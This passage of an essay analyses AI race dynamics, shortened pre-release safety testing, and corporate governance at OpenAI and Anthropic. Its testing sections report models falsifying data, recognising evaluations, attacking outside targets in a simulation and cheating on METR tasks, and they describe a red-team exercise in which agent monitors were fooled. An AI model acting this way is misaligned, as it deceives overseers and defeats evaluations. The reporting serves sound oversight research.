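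Slowing down also frees people and computers for safety work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), argues that AI companies invest far too little in safety and that shifting resources towards it would be in their own interest. He quotes a commentator who used to think delay was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers. If researchers can now do more safety work in a month, a month's delay is more valuable than it used to be.

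### Whether its presence makes the world safer

A careful developer at the frontier can show that strong safeguards are compatible with a good product, and other companies may copy its approach, as many did with Anthropic's safety framework. It can also publish research that its rivals use. Every customer it wins means less revenue for a careless competitor, which matters if that competitor would have spent the money on more dangerous models.

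But a careful developer that joins the race also gives its rivals another competitor to beat. In Gan's model, two developers take almost 28 months and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Adding a third shortens this to 18 months and raises the chance to 75 per cent. Gan treats the developers as equally careful, so the model leaves out any good example the newcomer might set. Another of his calculations roughly indicates how much difference that example would have to make. If all three developers devoted 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, they would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent. On these figures, even if the newcomer persuaded both rivals to join it in making that change, the risk would be roughly the same as before it arrived.

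A real company might do better than that, for instance by inventing a safeguard that made everyone's safety work more productive. People outside the industry can't easily tell whether a company has done so, and the companies are poor judges of their own contribution. Each can sincerely believe it is the careful one. If three companies reason this way, all three will race, even if none is the careless rival the others fear.

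Following the argument would also probably make a company the most money. Its conclusion could still be true, but the company's belief in it is weak evidence, because commercial pressure could produce the same belief whether or not the premises held. An obvious test of sincerity is whether the company supports rules that would slow everyone, including itself. This test is imperfect because a company could also profit from such rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

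Anthropic partly accepts that letting developers judge their own safety is a problem. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Small risks that add up

Developers that accept the keep-pace argument will naturally judge their models by marginal risk, because they care about the difference their own participation makes. Suppose eight developers each offer a model with an independent 2 per cent chance, over a year, of helping someone to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 14.9 per cent. If one developer withdrew its model, the figure would fall to 13.2 per cent. Each developer adds less than two percentage points, so all eight would pass a test that allowed two points of marginal risk, even though the public faces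 the full 14.9 per cent.

The result is worse if the models are interchangeable. Suppose an attacker could use any one of the eight models, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will use one to cause a catastrophe. If a single developer withdrew, the attacker would use another model, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. Developers that count only their marginal risk would therefore count none of the 10 per cent total.

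Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One developer may well be unable to prevent the risks its rivals pose, but all eight developers acting together could, as could a government able to bind them. Anthropic's promise to disclose a high absolute risk at least keeps a low marginal figure from obscuring it, but disclosure doesn't reduce the risk.

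### Staying just above the least careful rival

A promise to remain more careful than the worst competitor does not guarantee any fixed level of safety. Suppose four developers block different shares of dangerous requests. A, B and C promise to stay at least five percentage points above D, the least careful, which promises nothing. Blocking requests annoys legitimate customers, so commercial pressure pushes A, B and C down to the lowest level their promise allows.

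| Developer | Requests blocked at first | After competition under the promise | After D cuts its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 35% | 15% |
| B | 80% | 35% | 15% |
| C | 70% | 35% | 15% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | 67.5% | 33.8% | 13.8% |

A, B and C have kept their word, but D has set the level for all of them. D could have this effect even if it were a small company with few customers. If the other three had promised to block a fixed minimum of 60 per cent, they would have stayed at or above that level whatever D did.

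The promise doesn't force anyone to lower safeguards, so a developer that resisted the pressure could stay at 90 per cent. OpenAI's competitor clause also forbids a change that would meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if OpenAI assessed each cut by its marginal effect, it could approve a series of cuts that looked small individually but together removed most of the protection.

### The oil companies' version

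AI companies that make the keep-pace argument, like the North Sea oil companies that warned of falling investment, tell a government that strict rules would deprive the nation of something it wants. In both cases, the industry has most of the information needed to check the claim.

The AI companies, however, have a better argument for speed than the oil companies had. If Britain had extracted its oil more slowly, it would have paid for more imports in the meantime, but no other country could have taken the oil left under its seabed. A rival can take an AI company's customers, and a dangerous model built abroad can do harm everywhere. The oil companies also argued only that strict enforcement would make Britain poorer, not that it would kill more oil workers. An inspector could accept that some oil would arrive late and still order a repair, but someone who believes delay is itself dangerous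 cannot reason the same way.

Governments have their own reasons to accept the argument. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and policymakers fear that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. It adds that the Trump administration has already used the danger of losing ground to argue against regulation.

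The administration's conduct mostly fits this warning. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

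But the same government has held models back. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks, and officials later delayed the full release of an OpenAI model because of its capabilities. Speed therefore can't be the government's only goal. It could still be trying to beat China, since it might hold back models that it thought could help rivals or expose American systems to attack.

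### Joint limits

If restraint achieves little when one developer acts alone but a great deal when all do, anyone who accepts the keep-pace argument should want limits that bind every developer. Even moderate limits could matter. In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed the most advanced AI by at most 12 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

Several companies have drawn this conclusion. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The call did not oblige Anthropic to pause before such a mechanism existed. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

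On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

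The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing themselves. A policy expert quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said many signatories wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the wording was much too soft. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. Still, the petition is useful evidence that rivals might agree to slow down under some conditions, because senior people at competing companies publicly said they might need to.

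OpenAI went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and shared international standards for when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. He did not make that promise conditional on what rivals do, so it is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep pace.

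Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties or limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race, although the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work.

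The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a signatory could keep these promises without slowing down.

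OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to a joint limit. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. One measure would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They said that every leading developer should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than lose human control, but this does not bind any rival.

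Checking compliance may be the hardest of these gaps to fill. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train AI models. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities suggests that inspectors would need to see models before release, since a company could otherwise break an agreement long before anyone noticed. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify, without waiting for legislation. But such an agreement between competitors could break competition law, as one of the OpenAI employees who signed the July petition warned. A government might therefore have to authorise the limits even if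 every company wanted them.

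## Shortened safety testing before release

AI companies are under no joint limit on speed, so each sets its own release dates. Those dates largely determine the evaluation window, the time staff or outside testers have to examine a model before the company decides to release or use it. A launch date can shorten this window even if the company's safety framework stays the same, much as a factory's production target can leave workers no time to clear a jammed machine safely.

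A tight deadline can mean that staff run too few tests to find a rare failure. It can also rule out tests that need a certain amount of time whatever the budget, such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, in which specialists look for ways to misuse a model. Even if staff finish every test, they may have no time left to act on a bad result by retraining the model, adding a filter or moving the launch. More computers allow more testing, but they help much less with slow tests or late results.

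### GPT-4o and o1

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

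In *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) put the testing window at nine days, during which some people worked more than 20 hours a day. Their sources said that safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for this reason, but now said the date could not change. OpenAI had reportedly chosen 13 May because Google was due to announce new AI products the next day. The sources also said the company had not finished or verified all its safety tests by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe.

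Both figures refer to OpenAI's own assessments in the run-up to launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a much longer programme, in which more than 100 outside red-teamers tested successive versions from early March to late June. This testing began about ten weeks before the launch and was still under way six weeks after it. Much of it concerned speech, and OpenAI held back some multimedia features at launch to continue its safety work. It published the system card on 8 August, 12 weeks after the public began using the model.

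A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". He had expected this problem, and in April he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

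This plan was sensible because a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between cancelling its event and releasing a dangerous model. But it could only help with results that arrived before the launch. After the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their views or do something. At the time, OpenAI's framework allowed it to release only models rated "medium" or below. OpenAI said the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and its system card rated persuasion as borderline medium. OpenAI may well have been right, but with more time for testing it could have settled the question before releasing the model.

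OpenAI denied choosing the date because of a rival's event, and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined when it released models. A spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

Four months later, there were similar complaints about o1, a model designed to reason through problems in steps. Some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, but Kahn and colleagues report that the chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed for a quick launch and that objections from several teams were overruled. One team was still refining the model's responses after the launch, work it would normally have finished beforehand. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely. Nobody reported how many days the testers had, so the case is better evidence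 that objections were overruled than that testing time was cut.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but only days with o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, and that some had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be "more cautious, not less". All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* reports that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, also said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only basic tools.

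The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two more specific complaints from the Financial Times report. One was that OpenAI had done fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, testers train a model further on specialised material, such as biology texts, to find out how dangerous it could become, which requires custom data and outside experts. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The omission suggests that OpenAI was dropping a slow kind of test, though cost or a belief that the test was unnecessary could also explain it. OpenAI replied that no common standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice.

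The other complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that developers are still changing. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint lets testers start earlier, but to give them plenty of time with the exact model that the public will use, a company has to delay the release.

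Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that automation had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the second version of its safety framework, published the same month, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models without as much new training, so releases came more often and tests had to be easy to repeat. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI uses slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, to check from time to time whether these tests can be trusted.

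This is a reasonable way to handle frequent small updates, since a six-month examination of each would mostly repeat the last one. The six months spent on GPT-4 are also a high baseline for comparison, because testers in 2023 presumably had to invent many methods that their successors could reuse. But if a model's automated scores stay below thresholds OpenAI set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group can clear the model without a deep dive. A danger that the automated tests miss could therefore go undetected through several releases.

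In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full safety assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods. A large enough increase in the computing power used to train a model would still trigger an assessment sooner. The change gave staff more time to improve each round of tests, but it also meant that a model could improve for longer between checks.

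### A model without a system card

On 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not release one because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

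Without a system card, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI ran or skipped the tests. The new framework applied to "every frontier model" that OpenAI planned to release and left doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could decide through its own definition of a frontier model whether a model needed the full process. Leaving out a full assessment was defensible if GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than models the company had already examined, but a short note explaining the comparison would have taken little effort.

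Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Goldman and Kahn (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) that developers were launching models well before they published the promised documents, or without publishing them at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad the company had updated it.

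### What more computing can replace

Suppose a model does something dangerous, such as stealing a password, once in every 10,000 runs on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |

If a model stole a password in 1 of every 10,000 uses on average, 10,000 test runs would miss the behaviour more than a third of the time. If people then used the model a million times a day, it would steal about 100 passwords a day.

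If each run takes ten minutes, 30,000 runs take about 208 days one after another, but five hours if 1,000 copies of the model run at once. OpenAI's argument for automation is strongest for rare failures, because a tester with a large data centre can learn more about them in a weekend than a tester with a single machine can in six months.

Extra computers don't shorten other testing work as they do the runs. If an automated monitor flags 1 per cent of the 30,000 runs, people have to read 300 records, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. A company can divide that reading among more staff. But if novices need eight weeks to attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help, extra computers won't shorten the eight weeks. If the developers find a fault and retrain the model, they have to repeat at least some of the tests on the new version.

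The calculation also holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. If it recognises 40 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, only 18,000 of the 30,000 runs can reveal the fault, and the chance of catching it falls from 95 to about 83 per cent. Testers could restore the original chance by increasing the total to 50,000 runs. If the model recognises every test, however, no number of runs will reveal the fault, and the testers have to design a more convincing test.

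### How long testers had in 2026

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, two of them with the fast access needed for large numbers of runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, there is about an 84 per cent chance that it would have seen no falsified data.

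Three days were therefore enough to find a rare fault, but Apollo still did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Its reasons were the limited testing time and Astra's awareness of being tested. In 41 per cent of samples at one high setting, and 51 per cent at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo was more careful than Piper Alpha's inspector had been about how much a short visit could show. OpenAI published Apollo's warning, but only on the day it released the model.

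The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a new test for Astra based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. AISI could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to Astra detecting that it was in a simulation. It was still running experiments on that question when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI does not say how long AISI had for these tests.

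OpenAI's own staff concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and the company released it on 3 September, so staff had at least 27 days with some version of it. Among other tests, they compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated tasks based on employees' past work. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. Automation makes such large comparisons possible in a few weeks. But OpenAI continued checking after the release. On 9 September it added more about the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted.

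More time would have only partly helped METR (2026) when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Running the same tasks again would not have shown which figure was right, though extra weeks might have let METR write tasks that were harder to cheat on.

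METR listed the access OpenAI had provided, including the final model and a version without the usual restrictions, but did not say how many days it had. The previous year, METR had received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

| Model | Year | Tester | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Safety testers | Six months |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | OpenAI safety staff | One week or nine days |
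| o3 | 2025 | Some safety testers | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | OpenAI staff | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | AISI | Not stated |

These figures show that in 2026 an outside tester could still get very little time with a model that OpenAI considered its most dangerous at hacking. They don't show a steady decline in testing time, because they cover different testers doing different jobs, and METR got four weeks with GPT-5 after the short tests of o3.

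Anthropic's current policy gives outsiders a longer period, 30 days, but for commenting on a Risk Report rather than testing models. They receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so they are reviewing a decision already made. Many of the models the report covers are already in public use. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing these reviews before its board sees the report.

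Some testing doesn't need to depend on a launch date. METR's progress report for June (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. METR thinks outsiders need this kind of deep access to find out whether models are learning to evade monitoring, which an ordinary test before release can't establish.

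### The European code on outside evaluators

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes outside testing a normal part of releasing the most capable models. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. The appendix with this rule also covers the time evaluators need, since an independent tester can do little if the model arrives the day before launch. Across the industry, outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

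According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint anyone with the right qualifications. The first exemption would suit a minor update, and would at least require the company to make the comparison that OpenAI never published for GPT-4.1. But this exemption relies partly on similar benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores may differ in how likely they are to deceive.

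### Whether pressure changed the decision

Faster methods explain part of the fall in testing time from months to days, but not why safety staff asked for more time with GPT-4o and didn't get it, or why OpenAI reportedly stopped fine-tuning its newer models to look for dangerous abilities. If automation had only made the old tests quicker, the people running them would have had less reason to complain.

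The case for bias is strongest with GPT-4o. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed employees, who may have had other grievances, but the preparedness team member who defended the tests also said afterwards, "Let's not do it again". OpenAI looked for a flaw in the tests that rated the model too dangerous to release, and found one. We don't know whether it would have looked as hard for flaws in a test that cleared the model. A company could find out by having people with no stake in the launch review both kinds of result.

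The override claim holds only if the company broke a rule, and shortening the testing period rarely breaks one by itself. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests before release, but its sections on testing set no minimum number of days. GPT-4o comes closest to an override, because Kahn and colleagues' sources said the tests were unfinished at launch. However, the preparedness team's representative said a week had been enough to complete them. With GPT-4.1, OpenAI avoided the question by deciding that the model was not at the frontier.

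A company could make such disputes easier to settle by promising outside testers a fixed number of days with the final model, then publishing the date they received it and any planned tests they had to drop. If the company shortened the testing to meet a launch date, anyone could see that it had broken its promise.

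## Investors, stock market listings and control of safety decisions

A company that gives testers more time starts earning money from its new model later. How much the delay matters depends on what the company owes, who owns it and who can overrule its managers.

Investors can influence the date of a launch without asking for one. An AI company orders computing capacity years ahead and has to pay for it out of revenue or new investment. Both depend on having models that customers prefer to a rival's, so a delay threatens the company's ability to pay for the capacity it has ordered. Managers know this when they read test results, even if no shareholder has ever mentioned safety to them.

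### From computing contracts to release dates

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had contracted to spend roughly $900 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes this figure from the final prospectus, along with the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, although Anthropic's customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. Failing to meet certain obligations could also put Anthropic in default on others and endanger its access to computers.

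*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion, slightly less than the payments due, even before staff costs. But revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion. The listing added about $117 billion. Together they would cover more than three years of payments at the current level, so Anthropic does not have to release a particular model in a particular month to pay its bills. The pressure is stronger in the long run, because even if Anthropic spent all that cash on its contracts, it would still need about $650 billion more to meet them.

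The share price may affect managers sooner than the contracts do. Suppose a month's delay to a model costs Anthropic a tenth of a month's revenue, or about $560 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the year's contract payments. If investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind and its shares fell by 1 per cent, the company would lose $13 billion of its $1.3 trillion value. Its bank balance would not change, but its managers and staff own shares, and the company may want to sell more shares later.

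OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale. In November 2025, Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, the company gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030.

Anthropic acknowledges the mildest of the three claims about profit and safety, that safety takes money or time. It writes in its safety framework that its goals for reducing risk can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Under the framework, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. This is a sensible check, because a company that has already promised a partner a model has less freedom to withhold it, but the officer is one of the company's own executives.

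### The two listings in December 2026

Anthropic's offering closed on 20 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at $81.3 billion without the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, compared with $75 billion for the rocket company SpaceX in June. Even at $81.3 billion, it was the largest listing ever. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

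The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This "fully diluted" valuation includes shares the company may have to issue later. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower valuation at a higher price, $97 a share, presumably because it excludes those shares. By the end of the next day the price had dropped to $88.91.

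OpenAI has had more difficulty. It announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026), but it now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says the company had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, and lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it expected.

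A company that is still seeking investment has reason to show investors an impressive new model, but also to avoid a scandal. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether investors worry more about OpenAI falling behind or about another incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What Anthropic told investors about risk

OpenAI's draft prospectus is apparently still confidential, but Anthropic published its own on 26 October. Its risk factors, the section in which a company warns investors what could go wrong, run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models are getting better at evading oversight, and that four of them gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

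Anthropic's warning about competition is the most relevant to production pressure. According to Mills, the company says that its success depends in large part on developing the best models, and that their abilities may therefore advance faster than its ability to "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. AI models also now do a growing share of the company's research, including the safety research that would reveal such a gap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that misaligned models could undermine that work.

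These statements are weaker evidence than they look. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about. A warning that development may outpace safety work shows that the company's managers and lawyers consider the conflict real enough to disclose, but not that safety work has already fallen behind. The disclosure supports the mild claim and makes the bias claim more plausible.

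Critics disagree about what is wrong with the document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it barely covers the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the business needs the same ability that would trigger much stronger safeguards under the company's safety framework. A manager deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold would be judging both whether the business plan is succeeding and whether the company needs to take costly precautions.

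### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose besides making money. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance the financial interests of its shareholders, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by a model can't sue the company for breaching this duty. The duty mainly protects directors who want to put safety first from shareholders who object.

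Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the duty might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. The shares then sold above the planned range of $70 to $78, so the duty evidently didn't drive investors away, though nobody knows what they would have paid without it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure the board takes the duty seriously. It has five positions for trustees, who should have no financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of that vote through a single share with no claim on profits.

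This arrangement leaves outside investors with very little formal power. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither their shares nor those that the seven technology companies bought in November carry a vote on general matters. Investors had slightly more influence before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that one class of investors elected its own director at that time.

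Suppliers can also apply pressure through their contracts. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers it finance to pay the rent on that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that there is no evidence any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

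It is less clear whether the trust could stop a dangerous release. Except in marginal-risk cases, executives need only inform the board and the trust after they have decided. The board could presumably overrule its chief executive. If it refused, the trustees would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to act, and the model could easily be released before then. The trust is therefore better suited to changing the company's leadership than to stopping the release of a particular model.

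The trust's majority on the board has also been less reliable than the charter suggests. One of the four directors elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and under the charter in force at the time the chief executive broke ties. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the company's managers and investors. There is no sign that the two sides disagreed, but Anthropic was preparing to go public during those months.

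Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust's appointments give this view some support, as Anthropic recently announced that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, had joined it. Trustees who aren't AI researchers can still ask hard questions, but they will depend more on the company's staff for the answers. As loops complained in October, the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check all the conditions under which shareholders might change or dissolve the trust.

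### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation initially held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, but the foundation appoints and can remove all the corporation's directors. At the time of the restructuring, most of those directors, including Altman, also sat on the foundation's board, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

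OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a more direct check than anything at Anthropic. It belongs to the foundation's board, and it can require the company to add safeguards or hold back a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained these terms before they let the restructuring go ahead. They also obtained a rule that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests.

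| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
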